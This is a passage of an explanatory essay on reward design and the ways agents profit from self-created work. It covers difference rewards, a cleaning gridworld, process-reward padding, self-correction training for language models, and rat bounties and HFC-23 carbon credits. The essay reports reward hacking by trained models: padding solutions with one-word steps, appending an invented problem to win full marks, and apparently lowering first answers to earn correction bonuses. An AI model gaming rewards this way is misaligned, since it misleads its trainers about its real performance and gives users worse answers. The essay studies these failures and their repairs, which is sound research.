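This is the net effect of one member of a team, which researchers now call a difference reward. Wolpert and Tumer called their version the "wonderful life" utility, after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) explains that the subtraction removes much of the noise from the other agents' activity, which makes it easier for each agent to detect the effects of its own actions.

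A difference reward also makes agents account for the damage they do to each other. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, consider two routers with one packet each to send. They share a link that has a total cost of *x*³ when *x* packets use it, and each also has a private link that costs 2. A packet alone on the shared link costs 1, so both routers choose it, and the total cost is 8. Under a difference reward, each router bears a cost of 8 − 1 = 7 for joining the other on the shared link. One router then does better by switching to its private link, which lowers the total to 3.

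Without such a correction, an apparent improvement can leave everyone worse off. In their road example, six drivers travel between two towns by two routes, and each trip costs 83. After a low-cost road is built to connect the routes and every driver picks the route that is best for them, each trip costs 92. A gross count of roads built would still go up by one. In simulated data networks, routers that each sought the lowest-cost path produced costs up to 32 percent higher than routers using rewards based on this theory. *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) also reports better results with such rewards than when every agent receives the team's score.

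As with any net effect, the difficulty is estimating what would have happened without the agent. According to *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini et al., 2020), this requires a default action to replace the agent's own, and either the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. Wolpert and Tumer's variant, the "aristocrat" utility, avoids choosing a default by subtracting the average result over the actions the agent was likely to take.

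The comparison is easier with teams of language models, because a computer can replay text. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models in which a Thinker writes out some reasoning and a Solver gives the answer. The Thinker's reward is the pair's score minus the Solver's score working alone, so a Thinker that doesn't improve the score gets no reward. In their main comparison, this raised accuracy on the mathematics test MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward for all four models. Results on other tests were mixed, and one model fell from 57.5 to 45 percent on a set of competition problems. The method also used extra computation to score the Solver's solo answers.

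*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that removing an agent changes what every later agent reads, so it measures the value of the agent's presence rather than of what it wrote. The paper instead replaces one message with another that the same agent might have written, then lets the rest of the team finish. With four such reruns per message, the resulting ranking of messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on sixteen reruns. A model trained to predict the value of messages reached only 0.29. The reruns are trustworthy only if the record contains everything that influences what happens next, or if the computer can draw the random parts again. A team that acts on something outside the text, such as a real floor, may not meet this condition.

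Difference rewards stop a single machine from profiting from a loop, since the floor is no cleaner with the machine than without it, but a pair of machines can still profit. Suppose one machine dumps dirt on a clean square and another cleans it up. Without the cleaner the square would be dirty, so the cleaner earns 1 point. Without the dumper the square would be clean, as it is now, so the dumper earns 0. Together they earn a point for a floor that is no cleaner than it would be without them. Someone who owns both machines and collects both rewards can therefore profit by repeating this.

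The cleaner's contribution depends on whether the dumper is there. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves that a single number per agent cannot account for interactions of this kind. The Shapley value is a partial remedy. It averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. The cleaner contributes 0 if it arrives first and 1 if it arrives second, so its average is 0.5. The dumper contributes −1 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives second, so its average is −0.5, and the pair earns nothing in total. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, lists a method that uses Shapley values. Calculating them exactly takes a lot of computation, because each additional agent doubles the number of possible teams to evaluate.

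### Damage that goes unseen

Deducting every fall in the state score charges the machine for dust and muddy boots. An owner who considers this unfair can deduct only the damage that is traceable to the machine, but will then miss some of it. Let *p* be the price paid for cleaning a square, *c* the cost to the machine of one round of dumping and cleaning, *d* the deduction for each mess the owner traces to it, and *q* the share of messes the owner misses. On average, one round earns

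*p* − *c* − (1 − *q*)*d*

so the loop stops paying only when

*d* ≥ (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *q*)

With a price of 1, a cost of 0.1 and half the messes unseen, the deduction has to be at least 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If the owner misses nine messes in ten, it has to be at least 9. Under a net measure, the deduction *d* equals the price *p*. By the same formula, this is enough only if *q* is at most *c*/*p*. In the example, a net measure fails if the owner misses more than one mess in ten.

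The formula assumes that the owner credits every cleaning but misses some of the dumping. This is plausible if the machine reports its own work, because it has a reason to report cleaning but not dumping.

A deduction of 1.8 also applies to accidents. If a machine knocks over a plant pot and sweeps up the soil at a total cost of 0.1, it gains 0.9 if the spill isn't traced to it and loses 0.9 if it is. These outcomes average to zero, which is reasonable over thousands of spills but hard on a worker who has one accident a year. The owner is also unlikely to know *q*. Suppose the owner sets the deduction at 9 to be safe, when half of all messes are traceable. The machine then loses an average of 3.6 points per spill, even with the credit for sweeping up. It will score higher by leaving a dirty square alone if cleaning it has more than about a one-in-four chance of causing a spill.

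A large deduction also makes hiding messes more attractive, and the machine may be able to influence *q*. If it learns to dump behind the sofa and the share of unseen messes rises from 0.5 to 0.6, a deduction of 1.8 is no longer enough, and the machine earns 0.18 per round.

### Dirt under the rug

An agent can also hide dirt that was already there. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) introduces CleaningGridWorld to study this. It has 25 cells, of which four contain dirt and one holds a bin. The agent can move in four directions, cover the dirt in its cell with a rug, or vacuum. Vacuuming picks up one unit of dirt, or empties it into the bin if the agent is standing there. A simple sensor counts the cells that look clean, including those with a rug over the dirt, so its reading starts at 20 and can rise to 24. A separate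 "true" reward, hidden from the agent, counts the units delivered to the bin.

Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered all the dirt ended with an average sensor reading of 24.0 and made no deliveries. The policy that carried dirt to the bin ended with almost the same average reading, 23.9, but made an average of 3.6 deliveries.

Osei then trained an agent on one fixed layout for 500 episodes of 40 steps. Its reward was the plain difference in the sensor reading, plus a potential-based reward for approaching dirt or the bin. After training, the agent used the rug twice and delivered nothing. The reward was already a net measure, since any fall in the reading would have lowered it by as much as an equal rise had raised it. Net measurement removes the gain from cycles that return the reading to its starting value, but covering dirt raises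 the reading once and keeps it there.

The paper's figures for this agent are slightly inconsistent. A final reading of 23 implies a rise of 3, but a later check gives a rise of 2, which matches the two covered cells. The agent delivers nothing in either case, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the main finding.

To stop the covering, Osei deducted 2 points each time the agent used the rug on dirt, and 2 more if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Covering a cell earned 1 point, so it now lost 1 overall. The new agent never used the rug and delivered two of the four units. Osei also changed the training, which ran for 800 episodes and took half of every batch of data from recorded demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and performance slid back toward that of the first agent even though the deduction was still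 in place. The demonstrations probably account for much of the improvement.

Osei also proves an identity for this world. Counting one unit of cost for each covered cell and for any dirt still in the agent's hands at the end,

rise in sensor reading = deliveries + cost

Each unit of dirt that the agent covers, delivers or is still carrying at the end adds one to both the reading and the right-hand side. Untouched dirt adds nothing to either. For the second agent, this gives 3 = 2 + 1. Since that agent covered nothing, the 1 must be a unit that it picked up and never delivered, although Osei describes the agent as free of both covering and abandonment.

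If a designer could cap the amount the rug adds to the reading at K, deliveries would never fall more than K below the rise in the reading. Osei proposes this cap but did not test it. The guarantee also depends on detecting each use of the rug, which the sensor can't do. In the simulation, the program records each use. In a real room, an owner who could measure exactly how much the rug added could subtract it from the sensor's rise to get the number of deliveries, and would no longer need to pay by the sensor.

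The "true" reward is itself a gross count, since it adds up deliveries and deducts nothing. It is safe here only because no action creates dirt, so the agent can never make more than four deliveries. If the agent could empty the bin onto the floor, it could deliver the same unit repeatedly. The identity would also fail, because if the agent delivered a unit, emptied it out and delivered it again, the sensor reading would be up by 1 and the count of deliveries would be 2, with no cost recorded. Rewarding the agent for the amount of dirt in the bin at the end would remove any gain from repeating deliveries, provided the agent could not bring in dirt from outside.

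## Language models paid per step or per correction

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its reasoning in steps and then states an answer. The simplest way to train it by reinforcement learning is to give it a point if the answer is right. The model then gets one number for perhaps thirty steps of work, just as a bicycle agent rewarded only at the goal gets one number for a whole ride. Researchers have therefore tried process rewards, which score each step using a process reward model, a second model trained to estimate whether a step is correct. If the training adds these scores together, it rewards a gross count of plausible steps, and the model being trained controls how many steps there are.

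### Padding

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested a reward that included the sum of step scores on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the problems in the MATH test set. Rewarding only correct answers raised this to 30.6%. With a reward for both correct answers and the sum of the step scores, the model solved 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and further training lowered the score more.

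The model had learned to pad its solutions. Asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, it began with five sensible steps that scored between 0.93 and 0.98. It then kept adding steps of a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", or an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but each one still increased the total. The solution earned 146.42 points, and since no step can score more than 1, it must have had well over a hundred steps.

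Like the boat in the lagoon, the model could score again without undoing anything first. Another step took only a word or two of text, so almost any positive score made it worth writing.

A penalty for length is hard to set correctly. Gao and colleagues took a sound solution and padded it in one of three ways, by adding nonsense at the end, repeating a step in the middle, or repeating the last sentence. With a penalty for each step, solutions padded in the first two ways still scored higher than the original. Dividing the scores by the number of steps failed on the third, because repeating a high-scoring sentence raises the average.

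Gao and colleagues propose two repairs. The first, Clip, picks a threshold η and replaces a step's score *p* with

min(*p* − η, 0)

A step that scores above the threshold adds nothing to the total, and a step that scores below it subtracts the shortfall. With η at 0.5, for example, the "ready" step would subtract 0.38 points. Because no step can raise the total, padding can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

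The second repair, Delta, pays each step its own score minus the score of the next one. The last step gets no process reward, because the check on the final answer covers it, and the step before it keeps its whole score. For a solution of five steps, the payments add up to

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) + (*p*₂ − *p*₃) + (*p*₃ − *p*₄) + *p*₄ = *p*₁

The sum telescopes like a potential-based reward, but with the signs reversed, leaving the first step's score instead of the final one. A solution of any length therefore receives that score times a fixed weight, plus the reward for a correct answer.

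Delta still trains the model on every step's score, even though the first step's score is the only one left in the total. Training credits each step with the rewards from that step onward, which add up to the step's own score plus the reward for correctness. The deduction that would cancel the step's score is part of the previous step's reward, so it doesn't reduce the step's own credit. That credit therefore depends on the step's own score and on whether the answer is correct, but not on the scores of later steps. This removes the incentive to write a step merely because it makes room for more steps.

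By the same calculation, a model still has a slight incentive to put off finishing, because a step that continues the solution gets its own score as well as credit for correctness, while a step that ends it gets only the credit for correctness. Using Clip first removes this incentive, because a clipped score is never above zero.

The combination also did best in the experiments, solving 31.4% of the problems, against 30.7% for Delta alone and 30.3% for Clip alone. These results show that the repairs prevent the collapse. They are weaker evidence that process rewards help, since a reward for correct answers alone had already reached 30.6%. Across six models, adding the repaired step scores changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points when the models gave their most likely answer. The gains were somewhat larger when the models sampled their answers at random.

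### The weakest step and the average step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame the problem on summing step rewards. When researchers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they commonly judge each solution by its lowest-scoring step, since one false step can invalidate a proof. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, applies the same principle to training. The worst step and every step before it get the worst step's score as their return, and later steps get zero.

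Their worked example is a solution with nine steps, of which the first three plan the work and the other six carry it out. The process reward model scored them

0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32

These add up to 2.54, a good total for a solution with four faulty steps. The distribution of credit is worse. If each step's return is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, the three planning steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six working steps have negative returns. Training on these returns makes planning more likely and working less likely, and can produce a model that plans but never solves anything. Under the weakest-step rule, each of the first seven steps has a return of −0.70. In practice, the method uses a smoother version that gives low scores extra weight, which puts the largest reduction on the fifth step, where the first error occurs.

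Cheng and colleagues report that training on the sum of step scores collapsed almost at once. Training on the lowest step score performed about as well as training on checked answers, in 30% as many training steps. But using the minimum favors short solutions, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. They saw models shrink their solutions to one step or none, and countered the one-step case by changing the baseline against which training compares solutions. Their best model also used checked answers for a tenth of the reward data, which further reduced exploitation of the reward.

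A model can still learn to add steps when its reward uses an average over steps, even though an average doesn't grow with the number of steps. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried a reward in which the share of steps marked correct counted for 40% and the process reward model's score for the whole solution counted for 60%. The number of steps rose throughout training. At training step 80, the model solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps. By training step 270, it used 39 steps for the same problem, with separate steps for remarks such as that 97 in base *b* "is another number in base *b*".

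An average rewards such splitting whenever a solution contains a mistake. With one wrong step in ten, the part of the reward based on the average is 0.4 × 9/10 = 0.36. If the model splits the nine correct steps into 29, that part rises to 0.4 × 29/30, or about 0.387, although the mistake is still there. The gain is small but easy to get. This reward gave the worst test results of the four designs that Rahman and colleagues compared, and a reward based only on the final verdict did better.

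Another of the four designs divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so a single step judged correct earned the full point, while one correct step among twenty earned a twentieth. Models responded by putting the whole solution into one step. The two designs pushed the number of steps in opposite directions, but in both cases the model changed how it divided its work and not how well it did the work.

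Rahman and colleagues found a more literal case of self-created work when they based the reward only on the verdict and did not restrict the format. In one example, the problem was to find how long a woman's walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The model answered 2.5 instead of 204 minutes. It then made up an unrelated problem, multiplying a row of two numbers by −½, and solved that correctly. The reward model judged the response as a whole and gave it full marks. Within 50 to 100 training steps, two of the three kinds of reward model the team tried were giving full marks to nearly everything, while accuracy on a standard test fell almost to zero.

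The appended problem was short and its solution was right, so capping the number of steps or deducting for mistakes would not have addressed this directly. The reward had to be tied to the problem the user had asked, which Rahman and colleagues did by allowing one marked answer per response and nothing after it. With that restriction and a reward model that explains its judgment of each step, training on verdicts alone averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for training on checked answers.

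### A bonus for improving on the first answer

A user can also ask a model to review its answer and try again. Language models have been poor at this, and rewarding corrections is a natural way to teach it. But the model writes both the mistake and the correction, so it could earn reward by making mistakes to correct, just as a vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning could spill dirt to clean up.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method called SCoRe, which they tested on Google's Gemini models. Let *r*₁ be 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *r*₂ be the same for the second answer. Ordinary training pays *r*₁ + *r*₂. Kumar and colleagues found that this taught models to give the best first answer they could and then leave it alone, which earns just as much on the training problems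 as real correction. They therefore added a bonus to the second answer:

α(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

The total reward is then

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁) = (1 − α)*r*₁ + (1 + α)*r*₂

If α is above 1, the weight on the first answer is negative. SCoRe uses α = 10, so a correct first answer contributes −9 to the total.

| First answer | Second answer | Total reward | Credit to first answer in SCoRe | Credit to second answer in SCoRe |
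|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 | 1 | −10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on the total would strongly encourage a model to get the first answer wrong on purpose, since a staged correction earns 11 points while two right answers earn 2. SCoRe avoids this by crediting each answer only with its own immediate reward, as an appendix to the paper explains. The first answer therefore earns *r*₁ and gains nothing from the later bonus.

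Separating the credit also changes the effect of the bonus. The first answer is fixed by the time the model writes its second, so a right second answer earns 11 points more than a wrong one, whether the first was right or wrong. On average, the bonus therefore has the same effect on learning as multiplying the second answer's reward by eleven, and it doesn't reward the model for getting the first answer wrong.

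The same network still produces both answers, so training on one can alter the other. As a further safeguard, SCoRe penalizes the model for drifting from what the original model would have written. A preliminary stage of training applies this penalty strongly to the first answer and rewards only the second. The main stage applies a much weaker penalty to both answers.

The results suggest that these measures worked. On MATH, the trained model got 60.0% of first answers right both with and without the bonus, and the bonus raised accuracy on second answers from 62.6% to 64.4%. On the programming test HumanEval, the trained model got 52.4% of first answers right, compared with 53.7% for the original model, a difference of about two problems, which is too small to show deliberate failure.

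Kumar and colleagues also tried crediting the first answer with the second answer's reward, discounted by a factor of 0.8, with α reduced to 1. The model went back to leaving its answers unchanged. A correct first answer had a weight of 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so the model gained nothing by failing on purpose. With α at 10, the weight would have been 1 − 0.8 × 10 = −7.

### When both answers share the reward

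In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) applied the SCoRe safeguards to a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and training collapsed until the reward reached zero. They suggest that the model's second answer was usually a near copy of its first. Among wrong second answers, 93% barely differed from the first, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the two answers are nearly the same, a penalty for changing the first also restrains the second, while the reward pushes the second to change.

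Their alternative, CoCoS, drops the strong penalty and uses the reward

(*r*₂ − *r*₁) + γ*r*₁ = *r*₂ − (1 − γ)*r*₁

Here γ sets how much of the first answer's score to add back after the subtraction, rather than discounting later rewards as it ordinarily does. At γ = 0 the reward is only the improvement, and Cho and colleagues found that the model often deliberately lowered the score of its first answer. That is the clearest case among these experiments of a language model making a problem to be rewarded for fixing it, although the evidence comes from training curves, not a test of the model's reasons. At γ = 1 only the second answer counts, and the model did not learn to correct itself. At γ = 2 the reward is *r*₁ + *r*₂, and training became unstable. Cho and colleagues chose 0.5.

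Unlike SCoRe, CoCoS credits the whole reward to both answers, so at γ = 0.5 a correct first answer still has a weight of −0.5. A wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 point, and two right answers earn 0.5. What keeps first answers from getting worse is that a good first answer makes a good second answer more likely. Suppose the second answer is right with probability *a* after a right first answer, and with probability *b* after a wrong one. Answering correctly the first time then pays only if

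*a* − *b* > 1 − γ

At γ = 0, honest first answers would earn more reward only if the probability of keeping a right answer exceeded the probability of repairing a wrong one by more than 1, which is impossible. At γ = 0.5, the difference has to be more than 0.5. After training, the model kept 96% of its right answers and repaired 20% of its wrong ones, a difference of 0.76, so on these figures honest first answers earn more reward at γ = 0.5.

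However, the 20% comes from problems that the model had really got wrong. It would presumably fix far more of its mistakes if it made them on purpose. Cho and colleagues show a program that failed every test because its function had the wrong name. The logic was sound, and the second answer only had to change the name. A deliberate mistake could hardly be easier to fix. The safety of γ = 0.5 therefore depends partly on the model not learning such tricks during training.

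It apparently did not discover them in these runs. First answers were right 45.0% of the time, up from 9.0% at the start of reinforcement learning and close to the 46.4% of a comparison method that trained only the second answer. Second answers were right 54.2% of the time.

That comparison method more directly removes the incentive to give a worse first answer. If the training holds the first answer fixed and adjusts only the second, subtracting *r*₁ reduces the reward for every possible second answer by the same amount, so the model cannot gain by lowering *r*₁. The drawback is that first answers get no training of their own. With another small model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, this method's accuracy rose from 36.4% on the first answer to 55.4% on the second, a gain of 19 points. CoCoS rose from 48.2% to 60.4%, a gain of 12.2 points. Ranking the two methods by improvement would therefore favor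 the comparison method, even though its final programs worked less often.

Cho and colleagues also replaced the pass-or-fail score with the share of tests that a program passes. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a program that already fails one test gets the same score if it starts failing another. With the finer score, final accuracy on the programming benchmark MBPP rose from 51.2% to 54.2%, and the share of individual tests that went from passing to failing fell from 3.4% to 1.9%.

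### Answering an objection

A related problem arises when someone else disputes the model's answer. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) train a model to argue against itself. The model answers, writes the strongest case it can against that answer, judges whether the opposing answer is correct, and then gives a final answer. Training rewards the first answer, the judgment and the final answer, but not the opposing case, so the model has no incentive to make its objections weak.

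A correct first answer earns 1 point, a correct ruling 0.4 and a correct final answer normally 1. The model loses 0.5 points if it abandons a correct answer, or if it rejects a correct objection and ends up wrong. If the first answer and the objection are both wrong, a correct final answer earns 2 points, because the model had to find it without help.

Abbasloo and Cheng acknowledge that rewarding a model for correcting a flawed first answer creates "an obvious exploit". The reward weights limit what this exploit could earn. A run that is right from start to finish earns 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4 points. A run that starts wrong, faces a wrong objection and still ends right earns 0.4 + 2 = 2.4. The same run earns only 1.4 if the objection is right. A deliberate mistake can therefore at best match an honest success, and the model may never recover from it. Any reward above 2 points for the correction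 would have made some staged recoveries worth more than a correct first answer.

The published breakdown of results implies that the share of correct first answers rose after training, from 68.2% to 72.9% for Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, and from 40.1% to 58.4% for a second model, Gemma-2 9B. This rules out the general decline that should appear if the models had learned to make mistakes in order to be rewarded for correcting them, though they may still have made an occasional deliberate mistake.

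### Corrections made and corrections lost

Models also undo their own good work even when they aren't rewarded for it. The same three papers record how many problems went from wrong to right between two answers, and how many went from right to wrong. The table below gives these as percentages of all problems. The "fixed" column shows gross corrections, and subtracting the "broken" column gives the net change.

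| Model and situation | Right at first | Fixed | Broken | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, told to correct any error | 43.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, using its own feedback | 43.8 | 2.8 | 8.4 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, using feedback from GPT-4.1 | 43.8 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, told to correct any error | 52.6 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 41.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash after SCoRe | 60.0 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 64.4 |
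| Qwen3-8B, facing objections | 68.2 | 14.3 | 19.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B after arguing with itself in training | 72.9 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 75.8 |

The first three rows come from Cho and colleagues and cover programming problems, with no training between the two answers. Feedback from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, produced five times as many fixes as a plain instruction to correct any error. But with that feedback, the small model broke more programs than it fixed, so its final accuracy was lower than on its first attempt. The plain instruction produced the fewest fixes and the best final accuracy, mostly because the model hardly changed anything.

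The stronger model's advice was more useful for deciding which programs to change. In a different procedure, GPT-4.1 checked each of several attempts before any correction, and accuracy rose from 39.3% to 49.8%.

Learning when to leave an answer alone also accounts for most of SCoRe's gain on mathematics. The net change in accuracy between the first and second answers rose from −11.2 points to +4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from breaking fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. But counting only breakages would also mislead an owner. Kumar and colleagues trained one version of Gemini on examples that included right answers followed by right answers, and it never turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so its accuracy stayed at 55.0%.

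The last two rows come from a harsher test, in which Abbasloo and Cheng asked Qwen3-8B 327 questions and had 17 challengers dispute its answers. Most of the challengers were other models, some far stronger. Before training, Qwen3-8B fixed 14.3% of its answers and broke 19.0%. After training, it fixed about half as many and broke a quarter as many. The untrained model would score almost twice as high on a gross count of corrections, although it ended with fewer right answers.

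Part of the improvement required no skill in judging arguments. The untrained model would have scored 68.2% by ignoring every challenger, 4.7 points more than it scored by listening to them. Training made the model more discerning, but it still scored only about 3 points higher by listening than it would have by ignoring everyone. It also became more stubborn. When the challenger was right and the model was wrong, it ended with the right answer 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1% before training.

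After Abbasloo and Cheng used SCoRe to train Qwen3-8B to correct itself, the model kept 49.1% of its right answers when wrongly challenged, compared with 53.3% for the original. The net gains that SCoRe produces when a model reviews its own work may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave when someone disagrees with it.

How a model should trade one kind of error against the other depends on how much each harms its users. A net count gives a fix and a breakage equal weight, but a user who has already acted on a right answer may lose more when the model reverses it than another user gains when the model fixes a wrong one. Trainers can adjust this trade-off through the penalties they set. When Abbasloo and Cheng raised the penalty for rejecting a correct objection from 0.5 to 2, the model defended its right answers 5.3 points less often and accepted correct objections 6.5 points more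 often.

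## Firms paid for each unit destroyed or processed

A language model can write a mistake and correct it within a single response, using very few resources. A firm that makes something to be paid for removing it needs equipment, raw materials and staff, and it leaves records. Those records show what the firm did before and after the payment changed, so they are some of the better evidence on self-created work. Firms have profited by making more of what they are paid to remove and by collecting two payments for the same unit.

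### Rats, cobras and the economics of bounties

Governments paid by the unit long before carbon markets existed. In 1902 the French colonial administration in Hanoi offered a bounty for each dead rat and accepted the tail as proof. Officials later saw live rats without tails, which could still breed, and discovered people raising rats on the edge of the city. *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003), by the historian Michael Vann, reconstructs the episode from colonial archives. Paying only for whole rats would have stopped people from releasing rats after cutting off their tails, but not from raising rats for the bounty.

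In a better-known story, British officials in Delhi paid for dead cobras, residents bred cobras for the money, and the breeders released their snakes when the officials cancelled the bounty. The German economist Horst Siebert popularized the story in his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*. It seems to rest on retelling rather than colonial records, so it illustrates the incentive but is not evidence that anyone acted on it.

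In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr argued that organisations make this kind of mistake all the time. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward research. One of Kerr's explanations is that managers like simple, objective measures, which often don't capture what they want.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled the problem mathematically in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the worker's effort, higher pay for a measured task draws effort away from the others. A fixed wage can then be best, if the worker would do some of the work without a bonus. In Hanoi, the measured task was killing rats, and the unmeasured task was refraining from breeding them. A higher bounty pays for more hunting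 but also for more breeding, so the best bounty is lower than it would be if nobody could breed rats.

### A by-product worth more than the product

The best-documented modern cases come from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let industrialised countries buy credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries. Each credit stood for a cut of one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, and allowed its buyer to emit that much more.

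Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a little HFC-23, a waste gas they would normally release into the air. Destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits, because the treaty's accounting treated the gas as 11,700 times as potent as carbon dioxide. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, factories could destroy the gas for less than €1 per credit, while credits sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008. Credits therefore sold for far more than it cost to undo and redo the improvement, which is what makes such a loop profitable.

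Let *Q* be a factory's output of HCFC-22 in tonnes and *w* its waste ratio, the tonnes of HFC-23 it makes per tonne of HCFC-22. If it destroys all its waste and there are no limits, it earns

credits = 11,700 × *w* × *Q*

Each tonne of refrigerant brings in 351 credits at a waste ratio of 3 percent and 117 at 1 percent, so a factory that improved its process enough to cut its ratio from 3 to 1 percent would lose two thirds of its credits. A factory could also gain by making refrigerant that nobody wanted, because the credits could be worth more than the refrigerant cost to produce. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues*, a 2010 request to change the crediting rules, includes one estimate, based on assumptions favourable to the factories, that revenue from credits was four to five times the production cost.

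### Two caps and how factories met them

The people who wrote the CDM's rules foresaw both problems and capped both quantities. Under the versions that applied to most factories, the waste eligible for credit was

min(*w*, *w*\*) × min(*Q*, *Q*\*)

Here *Q*\* was the factory's highest annual output in a period before the credits began, and *w*\* was its lowest annual waste ratio in that period or 3 percent, whichever was lower. A factory without historical data got a *w*\* of 1.5 percent.

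These caps removed the reward for exceeding the old levels, but factories still had a reason not to fall below them. Carbon Market Watch found that 11 of the 17 factories that had received credits by February 2010 kept their waste ratios at or just above the cap. Ratios had varied much more before the programme, so this is unlikely to be chance.

Two factories provided a more direct test. Each reached its production cap before the crediting year ended and then had a monitoring period in which waste could earn nothing. Both ran at much lower waste ratios during that period, one at 1.1 percent, though both had been above their caps when credits were available. This is close to the earlier test for intention, except that the rules removed the reward instead of an experimenter. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, reported the same pattern. The comparison is suggestive but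 not conclusive, because there were only two such periods among roughly 160 and running conditions also affect how much waste a factory makes.

Output also followed the rules. One factory made a steady 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its production cap, then cut production and at one point shut down. It restarted on the first day of the next crediting year. Two other factories stayed below their caps for several years, so the caps would not have stopped them from making extra refrigerant just to earn credits.

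The caps also depended on past data that the factories could influence. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, point out that the programme became public in 2003, but the rules used data from as late as 2004. They cite earlier research by Michael Wara showing that factories raised their output or waste ratios during those years. Similarly, a vacuum cleaner rewarded for net change has an incentive to dirty the floor before the morning inspection.

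### A benchmark below what any factory achieves

Carbon Market Watch proposed replacing each factory's historical waste ratio with a fixed benchmark of 0.2 percent. Every factory's actual ratio was higher, so making more waste would no longer earn more credits. Each tonne of refrigerant would bring in about 23 credits instead of 351, so factories would also have much less reason to make refrigerant just to earn credits.

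A low benchmark doesn't mean that a factory can destroy a small part of its waste and release the rest. The proposal deducts any HFC-23 that escapes, so credits depend on

11,700 × (0.002 × min(*Q*, *Q*\*) − HFC-23 released)

This rewards the factory for releasing less gas rather than for destroying more. Carbon Market Watch estimated that destruction would still be worthwhile at about $1 per credit, because most factories would already have paid for their furnaces.

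The CDM's Executive Board suspended the old rules in 2010, after its technical panel confirmed major loopholes, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011). A later version of the rules set the benchmark at 1 percent, just below the lowest ratio seen in the uncredited periods. In 2005, China had begun taxing the factories' revenue from credits at 65 percent, but they still received more per credit than they spent destroying the gas. A credit sold for €10 left the factory €3.50 after tax, and the destruction cost less than €1.

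Calel (2011), in a comment on Schneider's article, doubted that the board could keep its word about any benchmark. In Calel's model, a developer decides whether to run a polluting factory that is worthwhile only with credits, and the board then decides whether to issue them. If the board refuses once the factory is running, the factory releases the gas, so the board issues the credits. The developer expects this and goes ahead. Announcing a refusal in advance doesn't help because the developer doesn't believe it.

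The model leaves out the emissions that the credits permit elsewhere. If the board issues a credit for every tonne destroyed and the buyers use them all, total emissions are the same as if the factory had released the gas, so the board gains nothing by giving in. The board could also issue only enough credits to pay for the furnace. The developer would accept these once the factory existed, but they would be too few to justify running it in the first place. A low benchmark is close to this offer.

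Calel's dilemma was still real. After the European Union and New Zealand stopped accepting HFC-23 credits from companies in their own carbon markets, factories had less reason to keep their furnaces running. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese and Mexican projects and similar ones would release about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if they left the programme. Calel suggests paying for the destruction directly through an international fund, which would leave no profit in making more of the gas if it covered only the cost of destroying it.

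### Over-crediting and under-crediting

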